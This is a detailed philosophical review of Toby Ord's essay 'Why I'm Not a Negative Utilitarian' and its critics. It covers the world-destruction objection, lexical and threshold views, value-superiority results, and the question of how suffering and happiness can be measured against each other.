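# Toby Ord's "Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian" and the world-destruction objection

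## The world-destruction objection, from Popper and Smart to Ord and his critics

Negative utilitarianism is a family of moral views on which reducing suffering matters more than promoting happiness, or is all that matters. On 28 February 2013 the philosopher Toby Ord posted an essay against it, *Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian*, on his website. Ord is a founder of effective altruism, a movement of people who try to work out how to do the most good with the money and time they have. He wrote the essay for friends and acquaintances in that movement, some of whom, to his surprise, were negative utilitarians.

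Utilitarians judge an act by its results for everyone it affects. Ord divides any such theory into two parts: the principle that the right act is whichever leads to the best outcome, and an axiology, which ranks outcomes from best to worst. Classical utilitarians have a symmetric axiology, in which happiness counts for as much as an equal amount of suffering counts against, and the value of an outcome is total happiness minus total suffering. Negative utilitarians reject this symmetry. Suppose one world contains 100 units of happiness and 30 of suffering, and another contains nobody. A classical utilitarian scores the inhabited world at +70 and the empty one at zero. Someone who counts only suffering scores the inhabited world at −30, and so prefers the empty one.

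The best-known objection to negative utilitarianism is that it would make it right to end all life, because that would end all suffering. Ord objects to the asymmetry between suffering and happiness, not to utilitarianism as such. He distinguishes four versions of negative utilitarianism by how much weight they give happiness. The objection is strongest against the strictest version, which gives happiness no weight.

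### Popper's two notes

The modern debate begins in the endnotes of Karl Popper's *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), a defence of democratic society written largely during the Second World War. In a note to chapter 5, Popper lists three principles that he calls the most important in humanitarian and equalitarian ethics. People should tolerate everyone who is not intolerant, recognise that all moral urgency has its basis in suffering or pain, and fight tyranny, which for Popper means safeguarding the other two principles through legislation instead of relying on the benevolence of people in power.

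Popper proposes to replace the utilitarian formula "Maximize happiness" with "Minimize suffering", and to make it one fundamental principle of public policy, "admittedly not the only one". His reasons are partly political. The happiness formula seems to him likely to produce a benevolent dictatorship, and he thinks promoting happiness has much more to do with taste than relieving pain does.

In a note to chapter 9, Popper states the underlying moral claim, that from the ethical point of view there is "no symmetry between suffering and happiness". He holds that suffering makes a direct appeal for help, while there is no comparable call to make someone happier who is already doing well. He rejects a single continuous scale on which pain is simply negative pleasure, and holds that pleasure cannot outweigh pain, least of all when the pain is one person's and the pleasure another's. He also asks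 that people share unavoidable suffering, such as hunger during a shortage, as equally as possible. That demand doesn't follow from an instruction merely to minimise total suffering, since a total is the same however the suffering is distributed.

### The benevolent world-exploder

The earliest version of the objection that Simon Knutsson cites in *The World Destruction Argument* (2019) is by Ingemar Hedenius, writing in Swedish in 1955. Hedenius raised it against his own theory, a form of consequentialism on which goods cannot counterbalance certain evils.

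Three years later came a two-page note in the journal *Mind*. R. N. Smart (1958), in *Negative Utilitarianism*, gave the view its name and the objection its standard example. Laid out in steps, the argument runs:

1. According to negative utilitarianism, an agent ought to do whatever leaves the least suffering.
2. A ruler controls a weapon that would destroy the human race instantly and painlessly.
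3. If the ruler leaves it alone, the people now alive are certain to suffer something before they die in the natural course of events.
4. If the ruler uses it, nobody undergoes that suffering, and the weapon adds none of its own.
5. So, on negative utilitarian grounds, using it is the ruler's duty.
6. But using it would be wicked.
7. So negative utilitarianism is mistaken.

A single future toothache would be enough to satisfy the third step. The argument depends mainly on the sixth, which Smart mostly expects his readers to accept. He says a utilitarian could defend it by pointing to the enjoyments in the lives destroyed. In a footnote, he adds that conscious experience may be so remarkable in itself that it is wrong to deprive the unborn of it, though he finds the metaphysics of this feeling odd.

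Smart saw that the example does not quite work against Popper, who had two other principles and might call the world-exploder a tyrant. He answered that people resist tyranny because it leads to misery in the long run, which destroying the world would prevent. He added that if the principle against tyranny is independent of minimising suffering, the two conflict, and anyone who took minimising suffering seriously would give it priority. This last argument is weak because Popper's list gives no order of precedence, and Smart's example is almost exactly what the list warns against when it cautions against relying on the benevolence of rulers.

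Other remarks by Popper would also give the ruler reason to hesitate. In a later note to chapter 9, he urges people to distrust their own causal theories, especially when the immediate result of an action is evil, and he sees a great difference between sacrificing oneself for others and sacrificing other people. But he allows choosing the lesser of two evils when the causal link is reasonably certain, so these remarks don't clearly forbid the ruler to act.

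Popper eventually answered Smart in an addendum to the book's second volume. According to Ord, Popper supposed that the unpleasant conclusion would follow if "Minimize suffering" were the criterion of right action, but said he had never meant it as one. He meant it as one of three rules of thumb for public policy, not individual conduct.

Smart's brother, J. J. C. Smart (1973), himself a utilitarian, repeats the argument in a widely used book, *Utilitarianism: For and Against*. He calls negative utilitarianism "theoretically possible" but doubts that many people will accept it once they see its consequences. He describes a tyrant who would prevent "infinite future misery", an odd phrase given that he elsewhere in the book expects all sentient life on Earth to end. His brother's argument relied only on the ordinary troubles of people now alive. He does not offer the argument as a refutation,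 since someone might like the principle enough to accept its consequences. He also recommends the principle as a subordinate rule of thumb, because relieving misery is usually the most useful thing one can do and because people agree more readily about evils than about goods.

Sixteen years later J. J. C. Smart (1989), in a chapter also titled *Negative utilitarianism*, wrote that his brother had "extracted" the view from Popper's remarks. He thought it would be uncharitable to attribute the view to Popper himself.

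### Ord's restatement

Ord gives the objection only a few sentences. He says that a thoroughgoing negative utilitarian would support destroying the world "even by violent means", since the suffering involved would be small compared with the suffering of everyday life. Most people, he argues, want humanity to continue because they see some positive value in it, but a "hardline" negative utilitarian, who is simply trying to minimise suffering, cannot give that reason.

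The claim covers only "hardline" negative utilitarianism, the view that only suffering counts. The argument also applies to a view on which happiness merely breaks ties, because any difference in suffering settles the matter first. If happiness can outweigh suffering at some exchange rate, the verdict depends on what the future holds, as it does for a classical utilitarian. In the world with 100 units of happiness and 30 of suffering, someone who gives suffering triple weight gets a total of +10 and wants the world to continue. With quadruple weight, the total is −20.

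Magnus Vinding, who writes on suffering-focused ethics (the wider group of moral views, utilitarian or not, that give priority to reducing suffering), accuses Ord of misreading Popper in his short history. In the *Point-by-point critique of Ord's "Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian"*, published by the Center for Reducing Suffering, Vinding argues that the passage on asymmetry has nothing to do with the three principles, and that Popper called them principles of ethics, not practical rules for governments.

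Popper's text supports about half of this. The sentence about suffering's appeal for help refers the reader to the second of the three principles, and the statement of that principle refers back, so Ord could reasonably read the two notes as one context. But Vinding is right that Popper presents the asymmetry as a general moral truth. Popper offers the slogan based on it as a principle of public policy. In a passage quoted on the utilitarianism.com page *Karl Popper and Negative Utilitarianism*, he makes the fight against avoidable misery an aim of public policy and leaves the increase of happiness "in the main, to private initiative". He is dividing labour between the state and private people, and he takes the asymmetry for granted.

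Vinding also denies that the addendum Ord cites confines the duty to reduce suffering to public policy. Whatever Popper said there, "rule of thumb" is a weak description of what he called a fundamental principle in his earlier note. Both critics agree that Popper was not a utilitarian, which matters because the case for destroying the world requires a duty to minimise suffering that overrides everything else. As Vinding points out, someone can believe that suffering and happiness are asymmetrical and also hold other values that forbid destroying the world.

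### A murder, a mother's death and a hospital

Late in the essay, Ord applies the same reasoning to individual lives. Many negative utilitarians say that the average human life has negative value overall, and those who count only suffering must say so. Ord argues that a murder would then be good, other things being equal, and so would the death of one's mother. If only suffering counts, her death would be about as good as ridding her of all suffering and letting her live on in constant bliss, because either would leave her with no suffering.

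Her family would grieve, but Ord doubts that their grief could outweigh so large a benefit. She would die later anyway and cause almost as much grief then, and dying now spares her griefs of her own. R. N. Smart had dismissed the appeal to grief more brusquely. He argued that if death does the victim a favour, mourning out of sympathy for the victim is irrational, and a state could keep order by licensing murders. Ord also argues that negative utilitarianism implies that the best healthcare system would typically save as few lives as possible, and that reformers should copy North Korea instead of France or Germany.

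Vinding has several replies. He objects to calling an early death "good", since on a view that counts only suffering it can at most be less bad than the alternative. This changes the description but not the ranking, which is what guides action. His point about preferences is stronger. Some negative utilitarians count a thwarted preference as bad in itself, even when nobody feels anything, so they can say that a painless murder harms a person who wanted to live.

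He also applies the examples to classical utilitarians, who must agree that some people face futures with more suffering than happiness, and that these people's deaths would be good if nothing else changed. The parallel holds only for such people, whereas someone who counts only suffering must say the same of anyone who will suffer at all, even from a toothache.

On healthcare, Vinding would look to Belgium and the Netherlands, which allow a wide range of pain-relieving drugs and voluntary euthanasia. North Korea is a poor example even on Ord's premises, because a failing health service leaves many patients alive and in pain. But anyone who counts only felt suffering must still accept the awkward implication that saving a life does harm in itself whenever that life has more suffering to come.

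### Knutsson's comparison with classical utilitarianism

Knutsson's paper in *Inquiry* is a full-length reply to the objection. He argues that people who use the objection usually prefer some other form of consequentialism, and that equally persuasive objections of the same kind apply to the theories they prefer. He does not try to show that negative utilitarianism escapes the objection. He considers negative utilitarianism in its strict form, calls the classical theory "traditional", and collects five cases from earlier writers. In each case, the theory in question implies that killing everyone would be right.

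| Case | Theory it tells against | Situation |
|---|---|---|
| Elimination | Negative | Someone can painlessly kill all humans, or all sentient beings on Earth. |
| Paradise with Suffering | Negative | The world is a paradise that would still contain some suffering, perhaps mild and brief. |
| Traditional Utilitarian Elimination | Classical | If life continues, future suffering will exceed future happiness. |
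| Suboptimal Earth | Classical | New beings can take the place of everyone on Earth, and total well-being would be greater, perhaps only slightly. |
| Suboptimal Paradise | Classical | The world is a paradise with no suffering at all, but replacements would have slightly more well-being in total. |

The last two are forms of the replacement argument, which Dale Jamieson described in 1984: a classical utilitarian apparently cannot object to painlessly killing everyone if equally happy people take their place. If the replacements are happier, the killing becomes a duty. J. J. C. Smart had claimed in his 1989 chapter that a classical utilitarian could be a world-exploder only by being a pessimist like Schopenhauer. Knutsson answers that nothing close to such pessimism is needed. Smart was more vulnerable to this argument than most, because it depends on a preference for larger totals of happiness,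 and in *Utilitarianism: For and Against* he had admitted that he preferred a universe of two million happy beings to one of a million equally happy ones.

Utilitarians have already replied to objections based on smaller cases, such as the doctor who kills one patient to give organs to five others. Knutsson takes three of these replies and asks whether any of them works better for classical utilitarianism than for negative utilitarianism.

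Classical utilitarians can reply that this implication is less objectionable than it looks, because their theory justifies killing everyone only in some situations. Knutsson answers that the same is true of negative utilitarianism, and that in some situations only the classical theory justifies it. Suppose humanity's future holds 100 units of happiness and 30 of suffering, and its replacements would have 300 and 150. The classical total would rise from 70 to 150, so a classical utilitarian would favour replacement. Suffering would rise from 30 to 150, so a negative utilitarian would have to reject it. Saying that the classical theory justifies killing everyone in fewer situations overall doesn't help either, unless someone explains how to count them.

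Knutsson also argues that the loss would be smaller than people think, because sentient beings on Earth mostly fare terribly. He cites two experts' ratings of farm animals' welfare on a scale from −10 to 10. Both put caged hens near the bottom, at −8 and −7, but they differ by eleven points on chickens raised for meat (3 and −8), so the ratings give his claim only limited support. The argument also helps his comparison less than it might seem to, because if life on Earth is that bad and will stay so, classical utilitarians should want it to end too.

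He thinks perhaps the strongest point for the negative side is that killing to prevent something worse is among the least objectionable kinds of killing. His examples are a vet putting down a sick animal and a police officer shooting someone who is about to attack the public. Killing to create extra happiness cannot be excused this way. But the sick animal is killed for its own sake and the attacker is a threat, while most of the world-exploder's victims are neither badly off enough to want death nor dangerous to anyone.

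Knutsson does not believe that positive well-being exists, a more radical view that underlies these arguments. When he examines his own experiences, he finds that even great accomplishments bring mainly relief, and nothing he would place above neutral. He grants that others describe their experiences differently and is unsure what more can be said. Readers who believe they have experienced positive well-being will find it harder to justify destroying the world.

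Another reply is that killing everyone would never be the best available act in practice. Knutsson finds considerations on both sides for both theories. Any utilitarian has reason to compromise with people who hold other values. If only humans disappeared, wild animals would go on suffering with nobody to help them, and even if all sentient life ended, creatures that suffer could evolve again. On the other side, humanity's survival might spread suffering beyond Earth. He sees no clear advantage for either theory, and says that anyone who claims one must show it. For both theories, the reply fails to address R. N. Smart's case, which stipulates that the weapon would work. The reason it gives against killing everyone, that doing so might fail to reduce suffering, is also not one most people would give.

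A remaining defense appeals to indirect utilitarianism, the idea that people usually bring about the best results by following ordinary moral rules and cultivating good character, without calculating each time. According to this defense, a person with the best dispositions would never destroy the world. Knutsson points out that the act could still be right by the theory's own standard, and that the best dispositions for a president or dictator might include a readiness to do it. An indirect utilitarian would also want someone to calculate when the stakes are that high. All of this applies to both theories.

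He concludes that none of these replies helps classical utilitarianism more than negative utilitarianism, so the objection gives no reason to prefer the classical view. He expects the same result for prioritarianism, which gives extra weight to benefits for the worse off. His argument doesn't affect critics who reject consequentialism, since they can condemn the killing in all five cases.

Whether the need for replacements makes the classical case less troubling depends on what one found troubling about it. If it was the killing, replacement makes the case worse, if anything, because the inhabitants of Suboptimal Paradise have no suffering to escape and die for a slight gain to beings who would not otherwise have existed. Knutsson concentrates on this complaint, with good reason, since phrases like "even by violent means" prompt it.

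But Ord's diagnosis concerned the positive value of humanity's continuing, which is easier to isolate in a case without killing. Suppose everyone freely decides to have no children, and the last generation lives contentedly and dies of old age. (According to Knutsson, David Heyd's version of the objection mentions only collective suicide and abstention from procreation.) Someone who counts only suffering has nothing to regret in the empty world that follows, however good the lost centuries would have been. If happier successors replace us, extinction seems much less regrettable. The Swedish utilitarian Torbjörn Tännsjö, whom Knutsson quotes, even looks forward to humanity stepping down in favour of wiser and happier beings, first genetically improved ones and later artificial intelligences. So despite Knutsson's comparison, the theories still differ on whether losing future happiness is a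 loss at all. Knutsson, who gives positive well-being no weight, would say that it is not.

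## Ord's arguments against giving suffering absolute or lexical priority

Ord's four versions of negative utilitarianism, from the strictest to the mildest, are:

- **Absolute negative utilitarianism:** only suffering counts.
- **Lexical negative utilitarianism:** happiness counts too, but no amount of it outweighs any suffering, however small. The name comes from the way dictionaries order words. The second letter matters only when the first letters match, and here happiness matters only when two outcomes contain equal suffering.
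- **Lexical threshold negative utilitarianism:** there is some amount of suffering that no happiness, however great, can outweigh. Happiness can outweigh smaller amounts.
- **Weak negative utilitarianism:** happiness can always outweigh suffering, but suffering counts for more, for example at a fixed exchange rate.

Ord attacks the four versions of negative utilitarianism in this order so that a reader who gives up one can fall back on the next. A reader who retreats to the weak version then faces his worse-for-everyone argument, which he directs at all four. He admits that people can usually adjust a theory to avoid any single argument, but asks them whether negative utilitarianism is starting to look like "a bad thing to bet the future of our world on".

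### Utopia, potatoes and a rose thorn

In his indifference argument against absolute negative utilitarianism, Ord imagines a utopia full of love, excitement and joy, with no suffering. The utopia is in danger of losing almost all its happiness, which would leave its people with only mild pleasures, listening to muzak and eating potatoes, an example Ord borrows from the philosopher Derek Parfit. One person can decide whether this happens. If that person is an absolute negative utilitarian, they have no reason to prefer either outcome, since neither contains any suffering.

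Ord calls this "devastatingly callous", because the poorer outcome is far worse for everyone in it. He expects almost everyone who hears the argument to let happiness break ties, and so adopt lexical negative utilitarianism.

Vinding objects to the way Ord tells the story. Words like "threat" and "loss" suggest people who miss what they had, but nobody in the potato world minds anything. The story also begins in the utopia, which invites status quo bias, the tendency to favour things as they are. (Vinding cites a 2006 paper that Ord wrote with Nick Bostrom.) In Vinding's version, no world exists yet, and someone must create either a world of extreme bliss or a world of perfectly untroubled beings who crave nothing. He does not think it would clearly be wrong to choose the untroubled world. Epicureans and many Buddhists would go further, since they hold that intense pleasure could not improve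 on untroubled contentment.

Although the restated example no longer involves a loss, an absolute negative utilitarian must still say that the two worlds are equally good, and anyone who would choose bliss for beings who don't yet exist disagrees. Status quo bias can't explain that preference, or why someone already living on muzak and potatoes would accept bliss if they had to give up nothing for it. But Ord was wrong to think that the example "pretty much speaks for itself". It won't persuade people who sincerely believe that contentment lacks nothing, and he has little to say to them except that they would have to be crazy.

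The pinprick argument, which targets the lexical version, adds a small pain to the utopia. An inhabitant pricks a thumb on a rose thorn and finds that the pleasure of smelling the rose already outweighs the pain. If reducing everyone's pleasures to muzak and potatoes would prevent the prick, a lexical negative utilitarian must say that somebody ought to do it. Ord points out that this would be far worse for everyone, including the person spared the prick.

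Vinding answers that the pain does have a victim, the moment of experience itself, and that pleasure at another moment may not make up for it. He argues that if the choice starts from an empty world, only the utopia forces anyone into a bad state. He also reverses the story by supposing that people already live in undisturbed contentment and prefer it. Giving them a small pain along with intense bliss that nobody asked for might then look like the destructive choice.

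These replies help lexical negative utilitarians less than they help absolute ones. An absolute negative utilitarian who thinks contentment lacks nothing can explain why the utopia's bliss doesn't count. But lexical negative utilitarians accept that happiness is good in itself, so on their own view they are giving up an enormous good to avoid a pinprick. Treating each moment as a separate victim also means overruling the person in the garden, who thinks the rose was worth it. The pinprick argument is therefore the harder of the two to answer. A reader whom Vinding convinces has more reason to keep the absolute version than to make the move Ord expects, to the lexical one.

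### From agony to a pinprick in a thousand steps

Ord's example of a threshold view comes from the philosopher David Pearce, who wrote that no amount of happiness can "notionally justify" the horrors of Auschwitz. Ord shares the horror but distrusts anyone's intuitions, including his own, about whether the lives of billions could outweigh the suffering of millions, because people find it hard to feel any difference between a million and a billion. His continuity argument replaces that one huge comparison with many small ones:

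1. Between extreme agony and a pinprick lies a long sequence of intensities, each barely distinguishable from the next. Unless badness jumps somewhere, a million people suffering at one level is only finitely many times as bad as a million suffering at the level below. So a million people in agony is only finitely many times as bad as a million pinpricks.
2. A million pinpricks are only finitely many times as bad as one, unless at some point a single extra pinprick makes things infinitely worse.
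3. Some amount of happiness outweighs one pinprick, since anyone who denied this would be back at lexical negative utilitarianism. Ord suggests a happy year.
4. Extra happiness can go on adding value in tiny steps until the total is any number of times better than a happy year.
5. So some amount of happiness outweighs a million people in agony, and the same reasoning works for any larger amount of suffering.

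Ord gives no figures, so the ones here are only illustrative. Suppose agony lies 1,000 steps above a pinprick and each step is 5% worse than the one below. One person's agony is then 1.05¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1.5 × 10²¹, times as bad as a pinprick, and a million people's agony is about 1.5 × 10²⁷ times as bad. If a happy year outweighs a pinprick, and happy years add up without limit, about 1.5 × 10²⁷ happy years outweigh all that agony. Eight billion people would need about 190 million billion years to live through them. With steps of 10%, one person's agony would be about 2.5 × 10⁴¹ times as bad as a pinprick. So even if the argument works, it shows only that some amount of happiness would outweigh the agony, and that amount might be far more than will ever exist.

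To keep the threshold, Ord says, one must accept at least one of three discontinuities:

- There are two very similar intensities of suffering, and the slightly greater one is infinitely worse.
- There is some number of pinpricks at which one more makes things infinitely worse.
- There is a tiny amount of value such that no amount of happiness could improve the world by that much.

Ord finds all three very unintuitive, though not as bad as what the absolute and lexical versions imply, and he can imagine someone accepting one of them.

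### How large a break a threshold requires

The argument assumes that values behave like ordinary numbers and add up without limit. Vinding objects that this begs the question, since no threshold view could be true if values worked that way. Knutsson (2016), in an online reply to Ord, objects to the phrase "infinitely worse". Believers in a threshold need only say that some suffering is worse than certain other things, no matter how many of those there are. This ranks the suffering as worse without committing them to any ratio.

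Both complaints are fair, but much of the difficulty remains even without infinity. In *Value Superiority*, Arrhenius and Rabinowicz (2015) worked out how large a break a finite sequence must contain. They call one good strongly superior to another if a single instance of it is better than any number of instances of the other. It is weakly superior if some larger number of instances, perhaps a thousand, is better than any number of the other.

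Arrhenius and Rabinowicz show that, contrary to what many people assume, the first item in a sequence can be strongly superior to the last without any item being strongly superior to the next. Their example has three goods worth 5, 3 and 2, where each further instance of the same good adds half as much as the one before. Any number of 2s totals less than 2 + 1 + ½ + … = 4, so a single 5 beats them all. But the total for 3s approaches 6, so enough 3s beat a single 5, and enough 2s beat a single 3. Weak superiority does appear between neighbours, because two 5s make 7.5, which no number of 3s can reach.

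They prove that this weaker break is unavoidable if the ranking is transitive and complete, meaning that for any two outcomes either one is better or they are equally good. The strong break is again unavoidable if the ranking also satisfies Weak Independence, which says that swapping part of a whole for something at least as good never makes the whole worse. Cato (2026), in *Weak Independence Is Sufficient for Making Weak Superiority Collapse into Strong Superiority*, has since shown that under this condition even weak superiority between the two ends requires strong superiority between some pair of neighbours.

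The same results hold for bad things with the directions reversed. For someone who ranks enough agony as worse than any number of pinpricks, they come to this:

| Conditions on the ranking | Break between two neighbouring levels of suffering |
|---|---|
| Transitive, complete, Weak Independence | One case at the higher level is worse than any number of cases just below it. |
| Transitive and complete | Some number of cases at the higher level is worse than any number just below it. |
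| Transitive only | For some number of cases at the higher level, no number just below it is worse. |

If the threshold depends on agony being worse than any number of pinpricks, Ord is right that something odd must happen between two barely distinguishable levels of suffering. But he is wrong that one level must be infinitely worse than the other. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz leave open whether to reject superiority or to conclude that weak superiority is a smaller difference than it sounds. They suggest that the break is harder to accept when the goods are pleasures that differ slightly in intensity than when a theory recognises many kinds of good.

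Vinding (2020), in *Lexical views without abrupt breaks*, applies their work to suffering. Suppose three seconds of torment are worse than any amount of toe-stubbing, but one second is not. In the sequence of a stubbed toe followed by one, two and three seconds of torment, no item is strongly worse than its neighbour, yet the last is strongly worse than the first. The logic is sound, but a stubbed toe and a second of torment are not neighbours in Ord's sense. If a thousand intermediate pains are added between them, there must be a weak break between two pains that hardly anyone could tell apart.

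Another reply to Ord is to measure each pain with a pair of numbers instead of one. The first number measures agony and the second measures lesser pains, and the second matters only when the first numbers are equal. Agony at (−1, 0) is then worse than any number of pinpricks at (0, −1), and it makes no sense to ask how many times worse. But pairs that add up in the ordinary way satisfy Weak Independence, so this reply again implies the strongest break in the table. As pains get milder, the first number reaches zero at some point, and a single pain just before that point is worse than any number of pains just after it.

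Knutsson also suggests that the boundary may be vague. People can tell a bald head from a hairy one without believing that a single hair makes the difference. Roger Crisp responds to Ord in a similar way in *Pessimism about the Future*. His threshold is an hour of torture by electric shock, and he argues that it is as reasonable to think no amount of happiness could counterbalance this as to think some amount could. He says we know that the torture is agonising and that an hour of pain from a hangnail is not, even if we can't say which increase in voltage makes the difference.

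Vagueness can explain why nobody can locate the break, but it doesn't explain how to avoid having one. The bottom row of the table still applies to someone who says that some comparisons have no answer, and they can avoid it only by giving up transitivity or ordinary logic.

Crisp also raises a difficulty himself. A person offered a long happy life that starts with an hour of torture might reasonably prefer a painless death. If the torture came as 3,600 separate seconds, spread far apart, choosing death would seem mistaken. He replies that believers in the threshold must count the two as equally bad. People may misjudge the scattered version because they picture one second at a time and miss the dread of the next few minutes. A simpler reply is that the scattered seconds don't add up to the same suffering, since one second of torture doesn't involve dreading another minute of it.

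### A ceiling on the value of happiness

Knutsson also describes a threshold view that needs no break in the scale of suffering. The value of happiness might rise more and more slowly towards a ceiling of, say, 1 million units. Happiness could then outweigh suffering of 500,000 units but never suffering of 2 million. He finds Ord's statement of the option about "a tiny amount of value" hard to understand, and wonders whether Ord meant it to cover this view.

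On one reading, Ord's argument does cover the view that the value of happiness has an upper limit. Suppose that limit is a million units. In a world with no happiness, more happiness could add up to a million units, so happiness can add any tiny amount in at least some worlds. But once existing happiness is worth 999,999.5 units, more happiness could not add even one. Ord's phrase "additional happiness" in this step fits this reading. However, "discontinuity" is the wrong word for the limit, because the value rises smoothly towards it.

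Putting a ceiling on the value of happiness creates other problems. If suffering has no ceiling and a pinprick counts as one unit, no amount of happiness could outweigh 1,000,001 pinpricks. Someone who wanted only agony to have this priority would have to put a ceiling on mild pains too, which would bring back the break between agony and pinpricks. The value of a new happy life would also depend on how much happiness exists elsewhere, even on distant planets or in the ancient past.

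A Substack essay, *Against Lexical Suffering Focused Utilitarianism*, makes a related objection. If the world's total suffering is just below the threshold, avoiding a pain as slight as stepping on a Lego brick would matter more than giving billions of people the greatest joy imaginable. Knutsson's ceiling avoids this as long as happiness is well below it, because extra joy keeps its value whether or not suffering has passed the threshold. But if happiness is only half a unit below the ceiling, a pain of one unit outweighs any amount of added joy.

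### Mogensen's argument for a threshold

In *The weight of suffering* (2022), Mogensen adopts Ord's label "lexical threshold negative utilitarianism" and derives the view from principles that many people find plausible, though he does not endorse it. The final version appeared in the *Journal of Philosophy* in 2024.

His version is about whole lives. There is a kind of tortured life so bad that adding even one makes the world worse, however many good lives come with it. He assumes that the ranking of populations is complete, transitive and separable, which means that people whom a choice doesn't affect make no difference to which option is better. He then adds two claims:

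- Some number of tortured lives is worse than any number of lives that are almost, but not quite, worth living.
- Adding good lives, however many and however good, makes the world worse if enough lives that are not worth living come with them.

If a million tortured lives are worse than any number of slightly bad ones, then so is a single tortured life. Otherwise, some number of slightly bad lives, say a thousand, would be at least as bad as one tortured life. By separability, two thousand would then be at least as bad as two tortured lives, and so on until a billion were at least as bad as a million, which contradicts the assumption. By the other claim, adding a trillion excellent lives along with some number of slightly bad ones, say 10²⁰, would make the world worse. One tortured life is worse than all 10²⁰ slightly bad lives, so adding the trillion excellent lives along with one tortured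 life would also make the world worse.

People convinced by Ord's continuity argument will reject the claim about tortured lives, since a series of small steps leads from a tortured life to a slightly bad one. The natural conclusion for them is that a large enough population whose lives fall just short of being worth living is worse than ten billion people in lifelong agony. Philosophers call this the Reverse Repugnant Conclusion, and most people find it hard to believe. Believers in the threshold avoid it, but because Mogensen assumes separability, they must accept the strongest kind of break between two neighbouring levels of welfare, which most people also find hard to believe.

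Mogensen himself doesn't find the threshold attractive on its own. He considers Ursula Le Guin's story about Omelas, a city whose happiness depends on the misery of one child. When he imagines the child in a far-off country, connected to the city's happiness only because rescuing her would destroy it, he no longer thinks that happiness is too little to justify letting her suffer. He thinks the threshold view's biggest problem is that it seems to make human extinction desirable, because some future life will almost certainly fall below the threshold. The view's defenders could set the threshold so low that perhaps no life would ever fall below it. They could also point out that a ranking of populations doesn't by itself determine what anyone should do.

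Giving up completeness barely helps, because some larger number of tortured lives, perhaps ten billion, would still outweigh any number of good ones. Mogensen compares that number with one estimate of 10²⁸ future people. A more promising response is that some lives are so good that no number of barely bad lives could outweigh them. A theory can allow this by representing the value of a life with a pair of numbers, one for what is deep and important in it and the other for trivial pleasures and pains. Nebel's *Totalism Without Repugnance* develops a theory of this general kind. As Mogensen describes it, a trivial difference in what is deep and important isn't enough to settle a comparison, and some populations can't be ranked against each other.

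### Gustafsson's cases and the replies

In *Against negative utilitarianism*, Gustafsson (2022) accepts that many familiar objections have counterparts against classical utilitarianism, and looks for one that does not. His main case, which Vinding quotes in the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to Gustafsson's "Against Negative Utilitarianism"*, is a choice between two outcomes. In one, everyone has a century of bliss followed by a pinprick. In the other, one person has a century of torture and everyone else has a century with neither pleasure nor pain. If the population is large enough, the pinpricks add up to more suffering than the torture, so anyone who minimises total suffering must choose the torture. This is a stronger case than Ord's rose thorn, because a defender can't describe the result as a world of untroubled contentment.

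Vinding offers a counterpart to Gustafsson's case, aimed at classical utilitarianism. In one outcome, everyone has a neutral century followed by one tiny pain. In the other, one person is tortured for a century, while everyone else has fifty years of tiny pains, fifty years of equally intense tiny pleasures, and two tiny pleasures at the end. With enough people, a classical utilitarian must choose the outcome with torture. That result is ugly, but the parallel isn't exact, because nearly everyone in Gustafsson's case would lose a century of bliss, while nearly everyone in Vinding's has almost nothing at stake.

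Believers in a threshold can avoid Gustafsson's main case by placing torture above the threshold and pinpricks below it, but he has another case for them. In one outcome, everyone has a century of bliss, followed for one person by the briefest and mildest pain that counts as severe. In the other, everyone has a century of pain just short of severe. The lexical view favours the second. Vinding replies that a sharp line between discomfort and genuine pain would not be absurd, and that views without a sharp line escape the objection. But if such a view ranks outcomes completely and transitively, and its threshold depends on severe pain being worse than any amount of mild pain, it must still have a weak break somewhere. The case works again at that break, with some larger number of people in place of one.

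The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *Infinite Dust Specks Are Worse Than One Torture*, defends the kind of adding up that Ord relies on. The essay restates Gustafsson's point as a thought experiment in which a mugger threatens one person with extreme suffering. The mugger could thereby get someone who holds the lexical view to inflict slightly less than extreme suffering on any number of people. In the comments, a defender of the lexical view replies that extreme and slightly less than extreme suffering feel extremely different, and that a series of reductions might never lead from one to the other. For example, subtracting 1/3 from 1, then 1/9, then 1/27 and so on never gets down to 0.2.

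But a torturer can lower the voltage in equal steps until it reaches zero. The reply works only if the victim's experience changes greatly at some step where the voltage hardly changes. Pain might behave like that, but that is an empirical question.

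## Ord's arguments against weighting suffering more, and the views he prefers

Someone who gives up thresholds can still hold weak negative utilitarianism, on which it might take ten units of happiness to make up for one unit of suffering. Ord objects first by asking what the units could be. He then argues that on the only scale that makes sense of the view, following it would sometimes make everyone worse off.

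### What the units could be

Saying that suffering counts ten times as much as happiness requires first deciding how much suffering equals a given amount of happiness. Ord sees no natural unit for either. Each might have a consistent scale of its own, but he can think of only two ways to put both on the same scale.

One way to measure feelings is by how good or bad they are morally. A unit of happiness is then exactly as good as a unit of suffering is bad, so a weak negative utilitarian who used this scale would be a classical utilitarian. The other way is by how much they contribute to a person's wellbeing, meaning how good or bad that person's life is for them. On this scale, it makes sense to say that suffering matters more morally than it does for the person who suffers. Ord thinks weak negative utilitarianism is coherent only on this scale, and this version of the view leads to what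 he considers his main argument.

Ord's point about the moral scale is correct but changes very little. Suppose Ann thinks it takes ten contented years to make up for one year of deep depression. On the moral scale, she scores the depressed year at −10 and each contented year at +1. She then gives every unit equal weight and counts as a classical utilitarian, but her choices stay the same. Anyone who trades happiness against suffering at a fixed rate would count as a classical utilitarian on this scale, whatever the rate.

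Ord's critics say he overlooked other scales for measuring pleasure and pain. Vinding suggests felt intensity. Knutsson describes a scale of just noticeable differences, the smallest changes in how good or bad a person feels that the person can detect. On this scale, a pleasure 40 steps above neutral and a pain 40 steps below it have the same magnitude, and one can still ask whether the pain is worse than the pleasure is good.

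Mathison's doctoral thesis, *Asymmetries and Ill-Being* (2018), defends the intensity scale. People can easily say that the pain of torture is more intense than the pleasure of a jelly bean, an example Mathison takes from the philosopher Thomas Hurka. Pleasures and pains of similar intensity also seem to take up similar amounts of attention. Mathison guesses that a morning coffee might be about as intense as the taste of cough syrup, and an orgasm about as intense as a broken leg. These guesses show how hard the scale would be to apply. If someone thinks the broken leg is far more intense, it isn't clear how to settle the disagreement. Comparing how much attention each experience takes up may not settle it, since a pain might hold someone's attention because it is so bad.

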